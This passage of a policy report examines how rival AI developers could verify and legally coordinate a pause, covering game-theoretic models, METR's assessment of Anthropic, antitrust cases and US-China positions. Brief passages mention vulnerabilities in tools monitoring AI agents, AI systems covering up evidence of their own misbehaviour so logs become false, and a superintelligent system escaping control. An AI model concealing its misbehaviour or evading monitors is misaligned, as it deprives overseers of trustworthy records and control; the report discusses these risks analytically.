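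|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and rental deals | Roughly how much computing a developer has | How much of it goes to customers, safety work or the next model |
| Data centres under construction | When capacity will grow, often months ahead | Which jobs run inside |
| Released models | The least that the developer can do | Stronger models that it keeps in-house |
| Hiring and departures | Which subjects the developer cares about | What its researchers have found |
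| Company reports and filings | What the developer wants, or has, to disclose | Whatever it leaves out |

Rivals cannot detect a better algorithm from outside the building. Alder and Birch, from the earlier deferral example, each have 100,000 chips and need a year to train their next model. If Birch found a method that needed half the computing, it would finish in six months with the same chips and the same monthly electricity bill.

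The share of research that AI does is just as hard to see, unless a company volunteers a figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A rival therefore can't tell how much has changed, only that something has.

### Why silence is ambiguous

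A developer that announces nothing for six months may have failed, run short of chips, paused for safety or built something it wants to keep secret. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and did not disclose this until the end of November. Until then, competitors had no reliable way to tell the pause from a secret advance.

How much a developer's silence reveals also depends on how often it normally publishes. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 30% chance that Birch has made a breakthrough, and a 90% chance that Birch would keep a breakthrough quiet for six months. If there is a 60% chance that Birch would be quiet for that long without a breakthrough, six months of silence raises Alder's estimate only to 39%. If Birch normally publishes so often that this chance is just 10%, the estimate rises to 79%. A developer that plans to say less, for whatever reason, would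 do well to explain why beforehand.

People who fear that a rival has made hidden progress can take risks they would otherwise avoid. *Safety Not Guaranteed* and *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* both give the example of the first atomic bomb. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but the worry lasted until the test, and the United States pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got.

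### Hidden projects and mistaken attacks

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain how poor visibility can cause a preventive war, even against a state that has not started a weapons programme. They distinguish economic growth, which a state's rivals can do little about, from deliberate military investment, such as a weapons programme. If rivals are certain to see the investment, the state never makes it, because it would provoke a preventive war, and peace prevails. If rivals might miss it, the state may try to finish the programme before they can react. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

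As a simplified example, suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have agreed to stop training. Birch would lose 0.1 by running a secret project. If Alder did nothing, Birch would gain 0.5 from the project and Alder would lose 0.5. Alder can block any project by starting a contest, in which Alder loses 0.1 and Birch loses 0.3, whether or not there was a project. Alder always starts a contest if it sees a project.

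If Alder can see none of Birch's progress, neither developer can stick to one choice. If Birch were always honest, Alder would never act, so Birch would gain by cheating. But Birch would not gain if it always cheated, because Alder would then always act. In equilibrium, each therefore chooses at random, and Birch cheats just often enough that Alder puts the chance of a hidden project at 20%, the level at which acting and waiting are equally good for Alder.

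| Chance that Alder sees a secret project | Birch runs one | Alder acts after seeing nothing | Overall chance that Alder acts against an honest Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| 25% | 25% | 67% | 50% |
| 40% | 29% | 44% | 31% |
| Above 50% | Never | Never | Never |

Alder does not need to see everything. Once it would catch slightly more than half of all secret projects, cheating no longer pays, and Alder has no reason to act on suspicion. Below that point, better visibility makes mistaken attacks rarer but does not make Birch more honest. In fact Birch cheats slightly more often, because Alder is less inclined to act without evidence. (This is separate from the way faster detection can undermine an agreement to stop on a set date.)

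When Alder acts on suspicion, it is wrong four times out of five. If it lost only 0.05 by acting, it would be wrong nine times out of ten, because it would act on weaker suspicion. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. For AI developers, this is a reason to worry about quick acts that lose a developer little, such as warning a government about a rival's model.

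Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the Iraq War. The United States invaded in 2003 after claiming that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and inspectors who searched afterwards found none.

The finding that transparency keeps the peace applies less easily to AI developers. It holds in the model because the observer could attack and everyone knows it would. Alder, however, cannot credibly threaten a contest over every training run that Birch announces. Without an agreement, seeing Birch's progress clearly might only confirm that Alder is in decline. Under an agreement, Alder can credibly threaten to restart its own training if it sees Birch cheat.

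Uncertainty does not always make conflict more likely. Standard models usually assume that states know about power shifts in advance, but in *Peaceful Uncertainty* states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. A developer that sees one impressive AI model from a rival might reasonably wait for a second before concluding that the rival is pulling away, though waiting is much harder if the second could be decisive.

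### Why inspection is hard to accept

Rivals may not agree to inspections even if seeing half of all secret projects is enough. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an inspection has to show enough to assure the other side that a state is complying, without showing so much that the state becomes less secure. Sometimes no level of inspection does both, so the two sides reach no agreement even though one would save them both money. Their cases are Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

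In the example above, an honest Birch with no visibility loses 0.24 on average from Alder's groundless contests. It should therefore accept an inspection that catches half of all secret projects, as long as the inspection reveals secrets worth less than 0.24. If the secrets are worth 0.3, Birch will refuse, and the suspicion will remain on both sides. If a better method halved the leak to 0.15, Birch would agree.

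States mainly fear that inspectors will learn where to attack. AI developers share that worry, since a map of a company's computer systems would help a thief, but copying is probably the larger problem for them. A developer that learns a better training method from a rival can use it the same week, whereas a navy that learns how many battleships its rival has must still build its own. The declining developer would welcome such a leak because it would narrow the lead, but the leading developer, which has the most to lose, must also agree to the inspection.

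### When knowing the gap makes a race more dangerous

An inspection that leaked no methods could still reveal who is ahead and by how much. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023; an earlier draft was titled *Information Hazards*) studies how this knowledge affects safety. Its model extends Armstrong and colleagues' race model by letting luck partly determine the winner. The key parameter is decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race.

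At the extreme, even the smallest lead always wins. If both sides know the gap and mind losing almost as much as a disaster (an enmity of 0.9), the draft's formulas give a 90% chance of disaster when the leader's capability is 0.09 ahead, 50% when 0.45 ahead, and none when at least 0.9 ahead. The danger comes from learning that the race is close, because each side can then win by being slightly less careful.

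When luck matters more, openness helps on balance, because rivals who cannot see each other keep taking risks in case the race is close. In one of the draft's simulations, openness switches from helpful to harmful at a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. At a decisiveness of 20, the same lead would win 88% of the time, and openness would be harmful.

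It is uncertain whether AI development is above or below that line. The draft suggests that a race is more decisive if progress comes mainly from scaling up known methods, and less decisive if researchers do not know which algorithms will work. Publishing a ranking might therefore be a bad idea near the end of a race, if there is one obvious path forward.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a capable follower that strongly dislikes the leader cuts corners while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if the follower catches up. If Alder is such a follower, telling it that it is slightly behind would be worse than telling it that it is level. A yes-or-no report on the trigger would avoid some of this problem.

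### METR inside Anthropic

The most thorough look inside a leading developer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones.

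METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

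That range makes a large difference to a rival. If the rival kept to Anthropic's old pace for a year, Anthropic would gain about four months on it at 1.3 times that pace, a year at twice the pace, and two years at three times. The rival's own speed is also unknown. When METR included models from all developers, it got a figure of 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

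Outsiders would have had trouble reaching this conclusion from what they could see. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so someone counting chips would have noticed nothing unusual. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, which outsiders also cannot see. Three of the models behind the finding were unreleased, and the last finished training only in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

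The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's uncertainty. Inside and outside views differed by more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

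Outsiders also could not rely on Anthropic's own account of its progress. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and it considered exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

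A trigger that depends on an exact measurement could lead to long disputes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic had much of the same data and were not commercial rivals. If a deferral had depended on a speed-up of exactly 2, Alder and Birch could have argued for months over whether it was 1.97 or 2, although nobody could measure it nearly that precisely.

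### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR also listed what it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

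Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He called the information commercially sensitive and argued that explaining the speed-up would be "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This shows Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since Anthropic could let METR reach a verdict but would not show competitors the evidence behind it.

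A rival may need only a trusted verdict to keep to a deferral. Without a deferral, competitors learn from METR's report that Anthropic may be pulling ahead, but not how to keep up.

METR's independence also had limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. An agreement that exempted safety research would need that check. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, METR took no payment, and it has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

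### Comparing ways to check

An agreement could use at least five methods of verification, which differ most in what they miss.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Speed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | How many chips a developer has, and where | Better algorithms, and what the chips are doing | Months of warning for a new data centre, none for a change of use | Rough estimates are available now |
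| Inspection of training records | Whether a declared training run was what the developer claims | Undeclared runs | Days or weeks after a run | Partly ready; needs common formats and trusted inspectors |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, pace of progress, actual practice | Whatever the developer keeps from them | Same day in principle; eleven weeks for METR's assessment | In use, with narrow terms |
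| Protected whistleblowing | Hidden projects and intentions | Projects that few people know about | Unpredictable | Developers could start by contract |
| Hardware and cryptographic proofs | That chips ran only permitted jobs, with little else revealed | Chips outside the system | Almost immediate | Mostly not built or not stress-tested |

Compute accounting limits the size of a hidden project, especially when combined with training records, though it would not have caught Anthropic's acceleration. Suppose Birch has 100,000 chips and can account for 90% of their time. The other 10% adds up to 120,000 chip-months in a year, a tenth of what its next model needs. Alder could accept that gap unless Birch also found a far more efficient method.

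An inspector can check a training record by having the developer save copies of the model at intervals, then rerunning randomly chosen stretches between them. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, rerunning 50 would have a 92% chance of exposing it. If it had falsified only 1%, the chance would be 40%. Whoever reruns the training sees the developer's data and method, unless the check runs on a computer that neither rival controls and that releases only a pass or a fail.

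Records are also only as reliable as the systems that keep them. In 2026 METR staff found new vulnerabilities in the tools that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and, working with Redwood Research, inside OpenAI. METR has also warned that AI systems may start covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour. A training log could then be false even if nobody at the company had decided to cheat.

Embedded evaluators can see what chip counts miss, and in principle could report a breach on the day they found it. METR spent eleven weeks on a broad research question. A yes-or-no check on an agreed trigger should be quicker, and would need to be if rivals' response window shrinks to seven weeks, as it may. But METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, so a quick check by newcomers could easily be wrong. Evaluators that hold two rivals' secrets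 are also an obvious target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Whistleblowers could reveal a project that a developer had hidden from its evaluators. If 50 people know about the project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any month, the chance that someone reports it within four months is 87%. If only ten people know, the chance is 33%. Whistleblowing may therefore become less likely as AI agents take over research, because a secret project will need fewer people. An agreement would also have to protect staff who report a breach of it, even if the breach is neither illegal nor dangerous to the public.

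Hardware methods may offer the best solution to Coe and Vaynman's problem. A chip could sign a record of each job with a key that the chip's owner cannot read, and a verifier could check the signature without seeing the model. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a training run stayed within a limit without revealing anything else, but the extra computing they need has so far made them impractical for the largest runs. Neither method would cover chips outside the system, so someone would still have to count chips.

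In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The researchers think states could eventually use these layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but found that most of the technology had yet to be built or stress-tested.

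Several layers of monitoring can work together even if none is very good alone. If each had a 30% chance of catching a breach and they failed independently, two together would catch 51%, just enough to deter Birch in the earlier example, and six would catch 88%. In practice, the failures would overlap, since a developer that had fooled its evaluators would probably have thought about its staff too. The burden of some monitoring would also outweigh the benefit of the agreement, as in Gan's model.

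Two American developers that wanted to start a short deferral in early 2027 would have to rely mostly on people. They could use embedded evaluators and a clause protecting staff who report breaches, along with usage records from the cloud companies that rent them chips. These measures might well catch more than half of all serious violations, though nobody has tested them against a developer that was trying to cheat. The METR assessment is weak evidence because Anthropic invited the evaluators in and had no agreement with a rival to cheat on.

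## Does competition law allow these agreements?

Two American developers considering a deferral would first need legal advice, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A promise between rivals to produce less is one of the clearest examples. Suppose Alder and Birch agree to stop training for six months. Their customers get the next model later, and neither developer has to fear in the meantime that the other will win those customers with a better one.

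An agreement to slow research can break the law even if it doesn't affect today's prices. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting they had done so.

An illegal deferral would also be hard to enforce. Courts generally refuse to enforce a promise that restrains trade, so Alder probably could not sue Birch for breaking it. A court could reject an arbitrator's award for the same reason.

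### Automatic illegality or a weighing of effects

US courts condemn some agreements *per se*, meaning without considering any justification. These are mainly agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Executives risk prison, for up to ten years, only for agreements in the *per se* category.

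Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a formal pausing agreement could fall into the category that courts condemn automatically. But Felstead adds that judges sometimes examine an agreement's effects first if they have little experience with that kind of arrangement, or if the product could not exist without common rules. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), for example, the Supreme Court did not automatically condemn a limit on televised college football, because sports teams have to agree on some things to hold a contest at all. It weighed the limit's effects and still struck it down. AI developers can make their products without common rules, so their better argument is that no court has yet judged a pause like this.

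### Is safety a defence?

Even under the rule of reason, the developers might not be able to defend an agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. In 1986 it also rejected Indiana dentists' claim that withholding X-rays from insurers protected patients.

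Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not parties to any sale. The second reason also applies to bridges, since a collapse can kill people who never hired the engineer, so the main difference is the scale of the danger.

Developers would be safer arguing that a measure helps competition. If hospitals refuse to buy AI agents until they trust the tests, a shared test could enlarge the market. That argument supports a shared test and perhaps a short delay to fix an agent that fails it, but not a general slowdown.

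### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a Sherman Act lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) in the federal court for the Northern District of California, alleging that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and seek triple damages and an injunction (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

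The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer, and the public replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the July statement by AI company employees. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their objection that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the engineers' case. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

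According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite Amodei's written statement that some discussions would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky. They cite Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver as evidence of intent. Amodei's request is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because someone who asks for permission may be planning to act only if he gets it.

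The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty is proving an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts suggesting that companies agreed to act alike, rather than doing so independently. The executives endorsed an essay but promised one another nothing specific. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, gave the plaintiffs better evidence when he confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. However, he said the work was about safety, and SpaceXAI was not part of it. Altman and Brockman's later complaint that they made decisions about pausing without knowing other labs' standards is also evidence against a secret pact.

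The plaintiffs must also show that the agreement harmed them. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could cite Anthropic's six-week delay or OpenAI's September pause as evidence of harm, but if each company decided alone, the delay and the pause were lawful.

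Suppose the plaintiffs proved that a slowdown made 20 million subscriptions, at $20 a month, worth 5% less for six months. The loss would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one defendant. The leading developers could afford that, but an injunction against further coordination might affect their plans more.

SpaceXAI tried to split off from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company split off. That ruling did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything, and as of early December the case is still at an early stage.

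### Do developers need a waiver?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the labs "or at least enable" their discussions with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Lehane said the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

They may have been talking about different things. The waiver would have let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour is probably lawful already, but agreeing on a maximum pace of development probably isn't. Some antitrust experts thought existing law was enough. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) reports that several cited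 an official statement that companies may share information about cybersecurity. That statement supports Lehane's position on safety talks, but it does not cover a joint slowdown.

Enforcers responded critically. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Koenig describes the exemption that companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, but Amodei had not described his waiver that way.

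Congress was divided over an antitrust exemption for AI. Senators had tried to add one to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Republican senator Josh Hawley said "No to the antitrust exemption" at a hearing on 30 September (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

### How exposed is each mechanism?

The ratings below are rough, because courts have not ruled on most of these arrangements between AI developers.

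| Mechanism | Legal exposure in the US | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer hires its own auditor | Low | Higher if developers agree to act on one another's results |
| Shared safety tests and standards | Low to moderate | Higher if the rules shut out rivals |
| Exchange of information | Low for incidents and test methods, high for prices and release dates | Lower if a third party passes on only a yes or no |
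| A pause that each developer decides on alone | Low | Higher if they give one another private assurances |
| A pause triggered by a shared auditor | Moderate to high | Lower if the tests are objective and leave no discretion |
| A direct agreement to pause | High | Removed if a law requires the pause |
| Payment or a share of profits in return for holding back | High | Lower if the payment has no such condition |
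| Merger of two leading developers | High risk that enforcers would block it | Lower if one of them is clearly failing |

Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they also help prove that an agreement exists. For example, the contract that would let Alder and Birch take a dispute to an arbitrator would also be the best evidence against them in a competition case.

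OpenAI's 2018 promise to step aside for a leading project has a similar problem. If OpenAI simply stopped competing, that would be its own decision, but Felstead thinks arranging with the other project to assist it could be an illegal agreement to restrict output.

Competitors that exchange information through a third party can still face antitrust claims. In July a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casinos that had allegedly fed private data into shared pricing software, according to The Legal 500. An auditor that passed current training schedules between AI developers could raise similar concerns. Doubts about the law may already limit joint testing. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models. But the companies may have left out unreleased models simply to protect trade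 secrets.

Benefit-sharing looks surprisingly risky under competition law. In 1980 a company that taught bar exam courses agreed to leave the Georgia market to a competitor in return for $100 per student and 40% of revenue above $350 per student. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face. If Birch promised Alder a share of its profits in return for Alder staying out of the next round of training, the deal would look much the same.

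A merged company could slow down as much as it liked, because a company cannot conspire with itself. But the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of two leading developers would be an obvious one to challenge. The Act also covers partial stakes, except for shares held purely as an investment. A stake in Birch would be more useful to Alder if it came with vetoes, but those would probably rule out the exception.

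### Routes to legal safety

Protection from federal enforcers is not enough, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can also sue.

| Route | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from the Justice Department saying it does not plan to sue | No | Yes, if the department agrees |
| New official guidelines | No | Yes, if they say so |
| Filing under the 1993 law on joint research | No, but it can limit damages to the actual loss | Probably not |
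| New exemption from Congress | Yes, if written to do so | Depends on the wording |
| Pause required by law | Largely | Yes |
| Separate commitments to a regulator | Not automatically, but plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement between rivals | Yes |

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Justice Department quickly issued letters to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate, as ProMarket notes. The department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and began asking for views on new ones in February 2026. The old guidelines had protected collaborations with up to 20% of a market, which would not help the leading AI developers much. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit protection for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity.

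The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. It would probably cover joint safety testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. He also supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt exchanges of information or assistance aimed at reducing risks from frontier models. The bill's wording fits the sharing of incident reports much better than an agreement to stop training.

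Standards bodies get similar protection if they are open and balanced and have an appeals process. The protection covers the body, not the companies taking part. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would therefore not protect them if they used it to agree on a slower pace.

A legal duty to pause would be the simplest way to avoid antitrust liability, but official encouragement is not enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies were liable for propping up prices even if officials had tacitly approved. President Trump's support for the White House Accord would likewise not protect a side agreement on the speed of AI development.

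Separate commitments to a regulator are more promising in the near term. In 2019 four carmakers each accepted emissions limits negotiated with California. The Justice Department investigated whether they had broken competition law, then dropped the investigation in 2020. Alder and Birch could each promise a regulator to pause whenever the regulator announced that any developer's model had failed a test. Neither would promise the other anything, though private talks between them about the terms could still create legal risk.

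### The European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". It can apply to American companies whose agreement affects European markets, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The three companies had restricted technical development without fixing prices, so the case could count against AI developers who agree to do the same.

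European law has an exemption, but the companies must prove that their agreement meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than is indispensable, and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers to agree to stop selling their least efficient washing machines, partly because this would reduce pollution. An agreement not to release models that fail a specific safety test would resemble that case more closely than an agreement to slow all progress.

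A separate EU exemption covers joint research, but it applies to competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The regulation, which Felstead quotes, also lists faster launches of new products among the benefits to consumers, whereas a pause would delay launches. A prohibited agreement is void, and a court in an EU country may have to annul an arbitral award that enforces it.

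### What this does to the bargain

These rules block some of the measures that would make a declining developer more willing to wait. In the two-period example, a ban on all transfers from the rival would raise the preventive-action pressure from 0.14 to 0.44. Even with a fully trusted floor of 0.4, Birch would have to transfer about 0.17 today.

Birch could lawfully sell Alder computing capacity or access to its models on generous terms, as long as it did not ask Alder to hold back in return. But then Alder could take the benefits and act anyway.

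The limits on exchanging information have a similar effect. Birch's training schedule and planned release dates might convince Alder that the expected shift was small, but competition lawyers would advise Birch not to share them. A trusted evaluator could instead tell Alder in general terms how large the expected shift was.

Competition law can also reassure a declining developer. If Birch became dominant and used its power to shut Alder out, Alder could sue under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which restricts how companies gain or keep a monopoly. This gives Alder some protection that does not depend on Birch keeping its promises, though a lawsuit might take years.

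### The case for keeping the limits

A slowdown can be profitable even if there is no danger. Suppose Alder and Birch would each spend $10 billion on their next model, but the new models would add only $12 billion to their combined revenue, because each would mostly win customers from the other. If both skipped that model, they would save $20 billion and forgo $12 billion in revenue, for a combined gain of $8 billion. Their customers would go without a better product. Developers' support for a joint pause is therefore weak evidence that it is needed for safety.

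Companies can also use safety standards against competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the tubing around electrical wires, packed a fire safety association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its code. They won by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court later refused to shield them from antitrust liability. Aidan Gomez of Cohere has a similar worry about AI and wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express, that the rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

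A pause among the leaders would give smaller developers time to catch up, so they have more to fear from standards that only a large company can afford to meet than from the pause. But customers would lose from an unnecessary pause even if the standards were fair.

A narrow exemption could answer many of these objections. It could cover only pauses triggered by an independent test, expire after a few months, exclude discussion of prices or customers, and let a court stop an agreement that became a cartel. Congress would find it much harder to justify letting Birch pay Alder to stay out of the market, even though Alder might not wait without the payment.

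## What about developers and governments outside the agreement?

A pause binds only the developers that agree to it. Suppose a third developer, Cedar, works in another country and is nine months behind Alder and Birch. If Alder and Birch stop for six months and Cedar keeps its usual pace, Cedar will be only three months behind when they restart. A second pause of the same length would put Cedar three months ahead.

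Alder and Birch would then both decline relative to Cedar, so the agreement may shift the pressure to act preventively toward Cedar instead of removing it. Cedar has not signed the agreement and offers them nothing, so even a small expected loss could be reason enough to act. Alder and Birch might stop suing each other and lobby together for a ban on Cedar's models.

How soon this would happen depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese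 and some months behind the best American models on sale. The full gap is harder to judge because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

Outsiders may slow down when the leaders stop, as they do in Gan's model, because they have less to copy. But one determined outsider is enough to undermine the agreement. If five outside developers could reach the frontier and each had an independent 80% chance of joining, there would be a 67% chance that at least one stayed out.

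### Why President Trump rejects a slowdown

President Trump's main reason for not slowing AI development is competition with China. On 26 September 2026, just after a summit with President Xi Jinping, he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also preferred not to work with China on AI because America was "leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

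Trump also thinks the danger is exaggerated. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the warnings a hoax and asked when business leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. He has argued that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that AI had "some bad elements" to manage, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

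A large lead is a reason not to share technology, but a poor argument against a short pause. A country six months ahead could stop for two months and keep most of its advantage. Trump's objection would be stronger if the lead were only a few weeks.

China has not offered to slow down either. Its foreign ministry criticised fear-driven calls to curb AI, according to NDTV Profit. The US and Chinese governments can still agree on narrower matters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

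### Would winning the race help?

Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins." In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar assumption for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They conclude that this makes racing more dangerous. A rival that expected to lose everything would have a strong reason to attack before the project finished, unless it could steal the technology and keep up. A system able to defeat every army would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

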